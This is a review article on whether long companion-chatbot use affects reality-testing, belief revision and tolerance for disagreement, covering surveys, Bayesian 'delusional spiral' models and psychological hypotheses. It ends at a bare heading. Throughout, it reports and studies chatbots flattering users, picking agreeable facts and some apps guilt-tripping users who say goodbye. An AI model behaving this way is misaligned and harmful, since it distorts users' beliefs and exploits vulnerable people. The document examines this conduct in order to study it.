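# Effects of prolonged companion chatbot use on reality-testing, belief revision and tolerance for disagreement

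## Companion chatbots and the three capacities in question

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to in everyday language for company, emotional support or personal advice. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, exist largely for this purpose. Many people also use ChatGPT, Gemini or another general assistant this way, alongside homework or office work. Both count as companion use because the term describes what the person is doing, whatever the product.

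A chatbot answers at any hour, never gets tired or hurt, and tends to take the user's side. Researchers in psychology and psychiatry have therefore begun to ask whether weeks or months of such conversation affect three capacities: reality-testing (telling what is real from what one imagines or fears), belief revision (changing one's mind when the evidence calls for it) and tolerance for disagreement. The effect could also be good, since a patient listener might help some people think through a worry or admit a mistake.

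### How common companion use is

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before a month-long trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used AI designed for companionship, while 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Younger people were more likely to have sought such conversations, and heavy users of AI in general were 11 times more likely. Because the participants had agreed to talk to an AI model for a study, these figures may be somewhat high for the country as a whole.

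People also blur the line between companion and assistant in how they use chatbots. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. Users of both valued the same things, including constant availability and what the researchers call "inexhaustible tolerance".

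Estimates of how many people in the United States use chatbots for emotional support or companionship vary widely. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and a quarter used them daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts the share who use them for emotional support or advice at 10%, and for companionship at 4%. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Yet according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social exchanges with AI. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the spread.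 Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day at work may well answer yes to a question about emotional exchanges and no to one about companionship.

The same caution applies to figures for young people. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported Pew's finding that 12% of US teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found a higher figure with a broader question. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children. A quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

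The highest figure comes from the JED Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. Nearly two-thirds of the 5,500 students in its research used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or in moments of stress, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). But the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, so they are not a nationally representative sample (The JED Foundation, *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

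A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world found that 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). If both percentages describe the same sample, at least three-quarters of those with an AI companion also had a strong in-person friendship, so only a minority could have had nobody else to talk to.

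### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user, whether or not the user deserves it. It comes largely from training. A language model first learns to predict text. Human raters then compare two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict their choices and uses those predictions to score answers, and the developer trains the model further to produce answers that score well.

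A slight human preference for agreement is enough to make a model agree too often, even if nobody intends it. Suppose that raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100. The scoring program learns to score agreement slightly higher, and a model trained to get the highest score will then agree nearly every time, since agreeing never lowers its score. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found such a preference in real rating data, where a match with the user's own views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Kirk and colleagues add that developers train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use them for months.

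On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it more sycophantic. Users soon posted examples of it extravagantly praising bad ideas, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which had weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it.

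Newer models are less sycophantic, at least by their makers' measures. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of test messages written to provoke them, down from 14.5%. But user demand can work against this improvement. Manoli and colleagues recount that when OpenAI retired GPT-4o that month, complaints led the company to bring it back for a time and to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

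Warmth and sycophancy often occur together, but they are separate traits. A chatbot can be warm and still tell a user that a plan is foolish, or cold and still endorse it. Relationship-seeking is chatbot behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulating feelings, self-disclosure or showing signs of personal interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score 100 AI models released from 2023 to 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, and the average score rose by nearly one point a year. Neither their study nor OpenAI's test covers the models of 2026.

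### The three capacities

Reality-testing is the capacity to tell inner experience from outer fact and to check one's interpretations against the world. The term comes from psychoanalysis. The psychologist Marvin Hurvich analysed the concept in 1970, and in 1973 he, Leopold Bellak and Helen Gediman published a scheme that divides it into three parts: distinguishing inner from outer events, perceiving and interpreting outer events accurately, and perceiving inner events accurately.

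An employee gets a curt email from a manager and feels sure of being fired. Distinguishing inner from outer means recognising that the dread is a feeling and that the email contains no news of a firing. Reading the outer event accurately might mean remembering that the manager writes to everyone that way. Reading inner events accurately might mean noticing that everything looks like a threat after a bad night.

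People often do part of this work by asking someone else. A colleague who knows the manager can supply a fact that the employee lacks, but a chatbot usually has only the employee's account. Users may not see this difference. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 35% of children knew that AI cannot tell true from false.

Belief revision means changing what one believes, and how firmly, in response to evidence. For example, someone convinced that a new diet has cured their headaches might keep a diary for two months and find as many headaches as before. This should lower their confidence, though perhaps not to zero, and formal models of belief can be used to calculate by how much. People can fail at belief revision by holding on to a belief too tightly, or by becoming surer without any new evidence, for instance because somebody keeps telling them that they are right. A related trait is intellectual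 humility, which is recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being open to correction. It is an attitude, and someone may sincerely profess it yet still ignore evidence against their beliefs.

Tolerance for disagreement is how much difference of opinion a person can take before feeling it as a personal conflict or withdrawing. For example, two sisters might argue about selling their late parents' house. One can argue for an hour and then stay for dinner, while the other takes the first objection as an attack on her character and goes home. The sisters differ in this way even if neither changes her mind about the house, so the capacity is distinct from belief revision. A person may update readily on written evidence and still be unable to bear contradiction from a sister. Other people tolerate contradiction well but are slow to revise their beliefs.

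### Overconfidence, odd beliefs and psychosis

Reports about chatbots and "losing touch with reality" often fail to distinguish between conditions that psychiatrists treat as separate. Ordinary overconfidence, which nearly everyone shows about something, is being surer than the evidence warrants, as when someone gives a business plan an 80% chance of success and even 30% would be too high. A firmly held odd belief goes further. A person may be convinced that they have found a law of physics that universities have missed, and may spend every evening on it, yet still hold down a job and be able to explain why others doubt the idea.

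The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, note that this definition does not cleanly separate delusions from superstition, conspiracy thinking, religious experience or what psychiatrists call overvalued ideas. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, point out that patients with delusions also vary in how convinced they are, how far the belief governs what they do, and how much distress it causes.

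Psychosis is a state of lost contact with reality, marked by delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought. An earlier edition of the DSM described it as gross impairment in reality-testing, which is why that capacity matters so much to this subject. Nielsen and Osler think this description is too simple because it treats psychosis as either present or absent and attributes it to a failure to tell inner experience from the outside world. In their view, psychosis changes a person's whole sense of living in a world shared with others. They regard it as different in kind from a worsening of other symptoms, though they allow that it sometimes develops gradually. A person with an anxiety disorder whose worry and insomnia grow after long nights with a chatbot usually still knows that something is wrong, and is not psychotic.

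They make the same complaint about the popular phrase "AI psychosis", which some writers define so broadly that it would include someone who is anxious and sleeps badly. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which describes a symptom without specifying a diagnosis. "AI-associated psychosis" is a narrower term for psychosis that begins or worsens in connection with chatbot use, or whose content is connected to that use. It is a descriptive term, not a recognised diagnosis, and does not imply that the chatbot played a causal role.

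The distinctions matter because each condition needs its own evidence. An experimenter can detect overconfidence within minutes by asking people how sure they are before and after a conversation. To show that an odd belief has become fixed, a researcher has to present contrary evidence later and see whether the person revises the belief. Only a clinical assessment can establish psychosis. A rise of a few points on a certainty scale therefore does not indicate mild psychosis, and a psychiatric case is weak evidence of what happens to the average user.

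### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to different conditions, such as an agreeable chatbot or a neutral one. This spreads lonely, stubborn and suggestible people roughly evenly between the groups, so a clear difference at the end most likely comes from the chatbot. But trials are usually short and safe, and too small to detect rare harms. If a severe outcome affected one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would have 0.2 cases on average.

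Observational studies measure people who have chosen their own chatbot habits. They can cover large populations and years of real use, and they can show that two things go together, but alone they seldom show why. A case report describes one patient or a handful in detail. It can establish that something happens and the order of events, but without a comparison group it cannot give a rate or show what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot. Collections of cases have the same limit when people enter them because they were harmed. Moore and colleagues studied conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group, and kept only those that showed signs of delusion. Their records can show what such conversations look like, but not how often ordinary conversations turn into them.

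The main difficulty in studying these effects is that people choose how heavily they use chatbots. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Its researchers say that lonely children may seek out AI, or that reliance on AI may crowd out healthier ways of coping. The JED survey found worse mental health among students who turned to AI in distress, but its research head, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data could not establish the direction of causation either. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said in the same report that preliminary data from other researchers suggest causation may run both ways.

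For all three capacities, a cause of heavy chatbot use can be mistaken for its effect. A person who hates being contradicted has reason to prefer a chatbot that rarely contradicts. A survey would then find low tolerance for disagreement among heavy users even if chatbot use had not changed anyone. Someone in the early stage of a manic episode, sleepless and full of ideas, may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and their family may later remember the chatbot use as having started before the illness.

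Statistical adjustment helps only with the traits that researchers measured. Following people over time shows which change came first, but a divorce or a lost job can cause both the chatbot use and the decline. Even a randomised trial solves only part of the problem when participants decide how long to talk. Comparing the groups given different chatbots is sound because chance decided who got which, but comparing people who talked for five minutes a day with those who talked for an hour is observational and has the same weaknesses.

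## Theories of how constant agreement could change a user

A theory can help separate cause from effect by specifying what should change, in whom and under what conditions. Researchers have worked out mathematically how constant agreement could affect belief revision, but they have only verbal accounts of how it could affect reality-testing and tolerance for disagreement. The verbal accounts are harder to test but cover more of what happens in a long relationship with a chatbot.

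### Evidence drawn from the user's own idea

The mathematical models use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. A reasoner who follows it multiplies their confidence in each hypothesis by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to total 100%. People do this imperfectly, but modellers assume an ideal reasoner to find out whether a problem comes from bad reasoning or would arise even without it.

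Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a bias in where a chatbot's examples come from. A user starts with some evidence, d₀, and mentions one hypothesis to the chatbot, h\*, picking it in proportion to how likely it seems. The chatbot answers with an example, d₁. The user then revises their confidence in every hypothesis h under consideration:

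p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The last term is the user's confidence before the reply, and p(d₁ | h) is how probable the example would be if h were true. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

An unbiased chatbot takes its examples from the world, regardless of h\*. The user's confidence tends to shift toward the hypothesis that best predicts those examples, and if the truth is among the hypotheses, the user's confidence in it eventually approaches 100%. A sycophantic chatbot takes its examples from the world as it would be if h\* were true. The user does not know this and applies the same formula.

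In a hypothetical group of 100 users, each puts the chance that a colleague dislikes them at 30% and the chance that the colleague is only busy at 70%. They also assume that a colleague who dislikes someone sends curt messages 60% of the time, while a busy one does so 40% of the time. Thirty of them tell a chatbot that the colleague dislikes them, and 70 say that the colleague is busy. The chatbot picks one message to show each user, chosen as if that user's suggestion were true. Eighteen of the 30 and 28 of the 70 get a curt message, and Bayes' rule raises the suspicion of these 46 users to 39%. The other 54 get a friendly message and drop to 22%, so the average across all 100 is still 30%.

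The users' average suspicion stays the same because the chatbot produced curt messages exactly as often as the users expected. Before any reply, each user would have put the chance of a curt message at 46%. The chatbot matched that rate because it drew on each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly the users believed it. Bayes' rule divides by the expected frequency, so in the average the actual frequency cancels it and leaves the belief that the users started with. If the chatbot had drawn on the real messages of a colleague who was only busy, 40 users would have seen a curt one and the average suspicion would have fallen to 29%, slightly closer to the truth. Further examples would bring it closer still.

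Although the average belief stays stable, each user's belief moves toward certainty. A user who suggests that the colleague dislikes them and keeps getting matching examples will become nearly certain of it. In the long run, about 30 of the 100 users become sure that the colleague dislikes them and about 70 become sure of the opposite, whatever the colleague actually feels. They all become more confident without learning anything about the colleague.

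In this model, the user's only mistake is to treat the chatbot's examples as a fair sample, so the effect doesn't require wishful thinking. The model predicts that agreement will raise confidence in true and false beliefs alike without making people more accurate. In a short number-guessing game, Batista and Griffiths saw players grow more confident without discovering the answer. The model also implies that fair evidence may make overconfident users less sure even as it helps them find the right answer. Someone who rates chatbots by how much clearer they feel afterwards could therefore prefer one that does less to help them find it.

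### How a conversation could spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model the conversation itself, round by round. Their simulated user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous will state that view in about 70% of rounds.
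2. The chatbot privately receives two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot picks a reply. With probability π, the reply is sycophantic, which means that it is whatever claim will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion just stated, true or not. Otherwise the chatbot reports one of its two facts at random.
4. The user updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

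The sycophancy rate π runs from 0 (never sycophantic) to 1 (always). The simulated chatbot is not designed to favor either answer. It validates only the user's latest remark, and any lasting conviction comes from repetition. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user reaches at least 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. They chose a high threshold to represent the point where someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

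In their simulations, the user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous. Suppose that vaccines are in fact safe, and that three facts in five point towards safety and two in five towards danger. If vaccines were dangerous, the proportions would be reversed. A fact that points towards danger is 1.5 times as likely in that case, so a reply that gives such a fact multiplies the user's odds on danger by 1.5. One such reply raises the user's confidence to 60%, three raise it to 77%, and five to 88%. After 11 it is 98.9%, and the twelfth takes it past the threshold, to 99.2%. A reply in favour of safety cancels one in favour of danger, so these totals are net of any replies in favour of safety.

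Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy (π) and measured how often users spiralled, meaning they became more than 99% sure of a false answer. A chatbot that is allowed to invent facts can confirm a user's belief in each of 12 rounds. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users spiralled. The replies did not depend on the truth, so users were as likely to become sure of the false answer as of the true one. With an impartial chatbot the rate was very low. The simulation's settings imply that fewer than 1% of users would see a run of misleading facts long enough to make them spiral. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was clearly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

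The simulations also included a chatbot that made up random claims regardless of the user's opinion, because inventing facts is harmful in itself. This chatbot caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every level. Random errors sometimes mislead a user, but they do not grow more one-sided as the user becomes more convinced.

#### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

Even a chatbot made to tell the truth can choose whichever of two true facts is more agreeable to the user. If a user has just said that vaccines are dangerous, and each fact independently has a 40% chance of supporting this, an impartial chatbot will report a supporting fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of the two facts supports the claim. The chance that neither does is 60% × 60%, or 36%, so it can support the false view 64% of the time.

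In some rounds the user voices the true view instead, and the same chatbot then finds a fact to support it 84% of the time. An undecided user therefore still tends to move towards the truth. The tendency reverses once confidence in the false view passes about 71%, because the user then voices it so often that the confirmations outnumber the corrections. Three misleading facts in a row take an undecided user past that point. These settings imply that, if the conversation had no time limit and every reply was truthful but sycophantic, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood.

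Another remedy is to warn people about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π). The user estimates π and the answer to the question together. If the chatbot keeps agreeing, this user concludes that its replies carry little information and discounts them. The table shows where each combination produced more spirals than an impartial chatbot did.

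| | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| User assumes that replies are impartial | At every level tested from π = 0.1, reaching half of users at π = 1 | From π = 0.1, with fewer spirals overall |
| User knows that replies may be sycophantic | From π = 0.1 to 0.5, with the rate falling from 0.6 | From π = 0.2 |

The warning greatly reduced the rate, but it remained higher than with an impartial chatbot. Moderate sycophancy was more dangerous to the forewarned user than extreme sycophancy, which is easy to detect. The truthful chatbot was also more dangerous to this user than the one that could invent facts, probably because selecting among true facts is harder to detect statistically. This suggests that a chatbot that cites accurately but slightly favours the user's side might be harder to guard against than an outright flatterer.

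Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π for leading models at 50 to 70%, based on a 2025 study that tested chatbots on medical and mathematical questions. The figure may not apply to conversations about a marriage or a theory of physics, and makers report that newer models are less sycophantic. The simulations are better evidence that the mechanism can work than of how often it works.

### How much depends on the assumptions

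The simulated user hears only from the chatbot. Suppose they also read newspapers or talked to friends, and gave each outside fact the same weight as a chatbot reply. Each reply from the truthful but sycophantic chatbot gives a user who keeps voicing the false view an average of 0.28 net confirmations (64% minus 36%), while each impartial outside fact takes away an average of 0.2 (60% minus 40%). Two outside facts per reply would therefore outweigh that chatbot, but it would take more than five to outweigh one that invents a confirmation every time. In this model, then, the same number of hours with a chatbot would do more harm to someone who has little other contact. A study could test this by recording both chatbot hours and other contact.

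Evidence from outside the chatbot can also be biased. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people tended to use web search terms that already contained their hypothesis, such as "caffeine health risks", and found results to match. A user who checks a chatbot's claim this way gets more evidence selected to fit the claim.

The user in these models also counts every reply as new evidence, although in a real conversation a chatbot may restate the same reason ten times. A user who gives each reply half its proper weight will still pass 99% confidence, but after 23 net confirmations instead of 12. If each confirmation counts for half as much as the one before, because the user recognises the repetition, confidence never rises above about 69%. Whether people discount repeated agreement in this way may matter more than any other assumption. An experimenter could test whether they do by having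 a chatbot give some users ten different reasons and others the same reason in ten wordings.

The models reduce belief to a single question with two answers, which could mislead in either direction. Real beliefs are connected. Someone who thinks that the neighbours are spying on them can look for a camera and fail to find one, which gives them more chances to discover the mistake. But they can also conclude that the camera is well hidden, and a chatbot can help them work out where. The models leave out this step because neither the user nor the chatbot in them can come up with a new hypothesis.

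Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist the chatbot's influence, but this holds only for people who take its replies seriously. A stubborn or bored person who ignores the replies reasons less well than the simulated user but is safe from this influence. Firm prior knowledge also protects people, since someone who initially gives the false answer a 10% probability needs 17 net confirmations to reach 99%.

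The word "delusional" is also stronger than the mathematics supports. At 99% confidence the simulated user is still open to evidence, and about 60 impartial facts would on average bring them back to 50%. A delusion, by the usual psychiatric definition, would not yield to evidence in this way. The models describe growing overconfidence, and perhaps a firmly held odd belief. If they are right about a particular person, that person should recover after seeing impartial evidence for a while, and if the belief stays fixed, something else is sustaining it.

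### A shared delusion with a machine

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a condition in which two people share a delusion and keep reinforcing it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. In this account the chatbot changes along with the user, whereas in Chandra and colleagues' model its level of sycophancy stays the same. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so a user's suspicious remarks may make its next answer more suspicious, and that answer may then reinforce the user's suspicion.

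Dohnány and colleagues point to users' confirmation bias (giving more weight to what fits one's existing beliefs), motivated reasoning and tendency to see a mind in the machine. The chatbot's replies can then feel like an independent second opinion from someone knowledgeable and kind, although much of their content is the user's own interpretation restated in better prose. Dohnány and colleagues also stress that "belief" is only shorthand when applied to a chatbot.

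To test whether a user and a chatbot could increase each other's paranoia, researchers had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One copy played workers with varying degrees of paranoia whose team had not invited them to lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to openly paranoid. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The influence was somewhat stronger from user to chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45) than from chatbot to user (0.37).

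The first of these results is informative because the experiment tested a real chatbot. The second is weak evidence about people, because a language model playing a worried employee may pick up its partner's tone far more readily than an employee would. Real conversations offer some support. In the chat logs analysed in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical model with influence in both directions fitted better than one without influence from chatbot to human. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common such loops are.

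If the account is right, a chatbot whose memory of the conversation is cleared at regular intervals should do less harm than one whose memory is kept, even if both are equally agreeable at the start. Chandra and colleagues' model does not predict this, because the effect it describes depends on the user's memory, not the chatbot's. An experiment that cleared the chatbot's memory halfway through a long conversation could distinguish between the two explanations.

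*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) divides the chatbot's side of the loop into copying the user's wording and style, generating content tailored to the user's history and ideas, and agreeing. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the three together produce an "amplification spiral", a phrase used by people who have been through one. The division is useful because each part could matter without the others. For instance, a chatbot might disagree with a user in the user's own vocabulary. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether closer imitation makes delusions more likely.

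The loop may also begin with the user. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe a cycle that often starts with homework or office tasks, moves on to personal and philosophical topics, and grows through trust, isolation and lost sleep. They consider it equally plausible that an existing psychiatric vulnerability leads to the intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, suggest measuring whether the effect of exposure depends on the person. Researchers would record hours per day and use at night, then test whether these predict symptoms more strongly in people with a history of trauma, poor sleep or mild psychosis-like traits. Such a result would fit their theory well, but it would not by itself show whether chatbot use leads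 to symptoms or symptoms lead to chatbot use.

### Drift in what seems true

Most users will never have a delusion. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder and presumably more common process called epistemic drift, a gradual, cumulative shift in what feels true or plausible. Nielsen and Osler quote an earlier definition of the term by Morrin: a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures". The earlier definition describes a loss of trust in what other people know, while the later one covers any slow change of conviction, including a harmless one, so a study of drift would have to choose between them.

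The central idea is that users treat a chatbot's statements as testimony and give them more weight the more reliable the chatbot seems. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that a friend is avoiding them, and a chatbot's replies imply 70%. If the user gives the chatbot a quarter as much weight as their existing view, their estimate rises to 38%. If the chatbot seems more reliable and the user gives the same replies equal weight, the estimate rises to 50%.

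Morrin and colleagues list chatbot features that might raise or lower this weight, and most of them suggest a testable prediction. A chatbot that remembers earlier sessions can return to old themes, which may make it seem more reliable and its story more coherent. A warm manner should increase belief change even when the content is identical, while expressions of uncertainty and well-judged challenges should reduce it. Fast replies encourage long sessions, and slower ones give the user time to notice a discrepancy or ask someone else. Morrin and colleagues expect such choices about personality and design to matter more than technical settings such as the randomness of the model's word choice.

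There is some evidence against giving warmth too large a role. Morrin and colleagues and Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people took more advice from a chatbot the more intelligent they thought it was, while how conscious they thought it was mattered less. But the study used general-knowledge questions, and users may well give more weight to a chatbot's kindness when they discuss something personal, such as their divorce.

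Epistemic drift can also move a user toward more accurate beliefs. If a trusted chatbot can make a false idea more plausible, it can do the same for a correction, and Morrin and colleagues point to trials in which a conversation with a chatbot lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The theory therefore predicts that the direction in which beliefs change depends on what the chatbot says, and that time spent with it mostly affects how much they change. Morrin and colleagues suggest that researchers treat major product updates as natural experiments by comparing users' language and beliefs before and after a company changes a chatbot's memory or manner.

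Another possible test is for the patient to stop using the chatbot. In some patients conviction weakens after a short break, while in others the delusion persists, which Morrin and colleagues think may be more consistent with an underlying vulnerability that the chatbot has activated. A break often also brings more sleep and human company, so an improvement would not by itself show that what the chatbot said had been the problem.

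### Drift in the sense of reality itself

Nielsen and Osler argue that talk of beliefs overlooks people's more basic assumption, ordinarily taken for granted, that they live in one world with everybody else. In phenomenology, the philosophical study of the structure of experience, this confidence depends on other people. Someone else sees the other side of a table, remembers an evening differently or finds a joke unfunny, and such small corrections help make the world feel solid and shared.

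A chatbot has no view of its own, yet it can seem like another person who sees things as the user does. Nielsen and Osler suggest that prolonged affirmation of this kind could lead to existential drift, a gradual change in what feels real and ordinary. The person might notice a growing tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the one around them. Or they might notice nothing, because the chatbot's company removes the loneliness that would normally make them realise they had lost touch with others. The second possibility is more worrying. It is also harder to study, because people cannot report a change they do not feel on a questionnaire.

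They do not regard existential drift as necessarily unhealthy. They compare it to what happens in cults and conspiracy groups, except that those groups have real members. They think the effect will be slight for most users, for whom the chatbot is one voice among many, and largest in people whose connection to others is already weak. They call the idea speculative.

Hudon and Stip draw on a distinction between the judgement that something is real and the immediate feeling of reality that usually comes before any judgement. They note that in schizophrenia the feeling is often what fails. A person could then answer every factual question correctly and still experience the world as distant or dreamlike. If prolonged chatbot use weakens this feeling first, reports of unreality should appear before any change in beliefs, an order that epistemic drift does not imply. Researchers could test this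 by measuring both feelings of unreality and beliefs in new users over time, and by asking relatives, who might notice changes that the user does not.

*Speaking to no one*, a related account, places the strain in the relationship with the chatbot. It uses the term "ontological dissonance" for the conflict between seeming to talk with a caring partner and there being no one who could be that partner. Leaving feels like a break-up, but users who stay have to avoid thinking too hard about what the chatbot is. Some resolve the conflict by deciding that the chatbot contains a real person who is being suppressed. This would explain why belief in a conscious chatbot is so common in delusional conversations. The account also predicts that relationship-seeking chatbots will produce such beliefs more often than equally agreeable chatbots that don't display feelings. The Bayesian models give no reason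 to expect this difference.

### Friction with other people

Chandra and colleagues do not model withdrawal from other people, but a small extension of their mathematics suggests one way it could happen. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a friend is well informed, and so right nine times in ten, and a 20% chance that the friend is just guessing. If the friend contradicts them on a question they were undecided about, the user has no reason to think less of the friend. But if the user was already 99% sure, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the friend is well informed from 80% to 46%. An overconfident user will therefore treat an honest objection as a sign of ignorance, even if they reason perfectly.

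This would lower tolerance only on subjects the user had discussed with the chatbot, so it would not explain a general loss of tolerance. A person might dismiss a brother's views on vaccines and still argue happily with him about football.

One theory, the raised-standard hypothesis, is that a person who gets used to an always-patient partner finds human impatience harder to bear. It resembles the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley's theory that people judge a relationship against what experience has taught them to expect. Someone who gets an attentive answer from a chatbot at two in the morning may come to find a friend's "can we talk tomorrow?" cold, even if the friend behaves as before and sees them just as often.

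Users may come to judge their friends more harshly by comparison with an agreeable chatbot. This is plausible but far from certain, because people can hold different standards for different kinds of company. Dog owners, for example, get endless patience at home but do not obviously come to resent their friends for being less patient. A chatbot may resemble a friend more closely than a dog does, however. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes pets as available and free of judgement, while AI companions also validate the user and appear to empathise. Researchers could test whether users compare chatbots with people by showing regular users and non-users the same recording of a mildly irritable friend and asking how hostile the friend seems. The hypothesis predicts that people will rate the friend as more hostile after weeks of chatbot use, even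 if they see their own friends as often as before.

The displacement hypothesis holds that people learn to live with disagreement partly by encountering it, so they miss that practice during the time they spend with a chatbot. De Freitas distinguishes several reasons why a chatbot might replace human company. It may satisfy the need for contact, so that the user no longer feels like calling anyone. It may also offer an escape from people's unpredictability, which Dohnány and colleagues think would appeal especially to socially anxious people and deprive them of chances to test their fears. De Freitas's third reason is that the user may start to look after the chatbot. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with guilt-inducing messages or simulated distress, and a user who feels responsible for the chatbot may give it care that would otherwise have gone to a friend.

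These reasons lead to different predictions. If chatbots satisfy the need for contact, people should be less inclined to call a friend right after a session. If chatbots offer an escape, the effect should appear mainly in anxious users. De Freitas predicts that feelings of responsibility and guilt will explain part of the link between chatbot use and reduced human contact, even after researchers control for how much comfort the user seeks. Unlike the raised-standard hypothesis, all three explanations depend on users spending less time with other people. If they are right, chatbot use that replaces television should do no harm.

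Other researchers expect benefits, because users can rehearse conversations with a chatbot with little at stake. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% had used AI companions to practise social interaction. Two sisters who disagree about selling their late parents' house, for example, could each rehearse the conversation with a chatbot in the role of the other. But if the chatbot is sycophantic and gives way at the first good argument, the user practises making a case but not hearing it refused. The practice hypothesis therefore predicts that tolerance for disagreement will improve only with a chatbot that keeps up some resistance, and that the improvement will show in later conversations with real people.

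The secure-base hypothesis comes from attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their carers. A child with a reliable parent nearby explores more because there is someone to return to. De Freitas argues that an AI companion can be a secure base for an adult. A user who knows they can get comfort afterwards may be more willing to raise a painful subject with a partner or to stay in an argument for longer. In this account, the chatbot helps by being dependable, so it does not have to disagree with the user. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for other signs of attachment, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable.

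The secure-base and displacement hypotheses differ on what a comforted person does next. Suppose researchers gave some people a supportive chatbot for several weeks and others none, and recorded their contact with friends and family. The chatbot users should have more contact and attempt more difficult conversations if the secure-base hypothesis is right, but have less contact if the displacement hypothesis is right. Each could be true of different people, so an average effect near zero might hide a gain for those who already have friends to go back to and a loss for those who do not. Researchers would need to measure people's social ties at the start to distinguish this from no effect.

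## How researchers measure these changes

To test these predictions, researchers need a measure of each capacity and a record of what the chatbot did. Most of the available measures are older than companion chatbots. Psychiatrists and psychologists designed them to describe patients or compare personalities, so these measures may not detect a gradual change in a healthy person over a few weeks.

### Reality-testing

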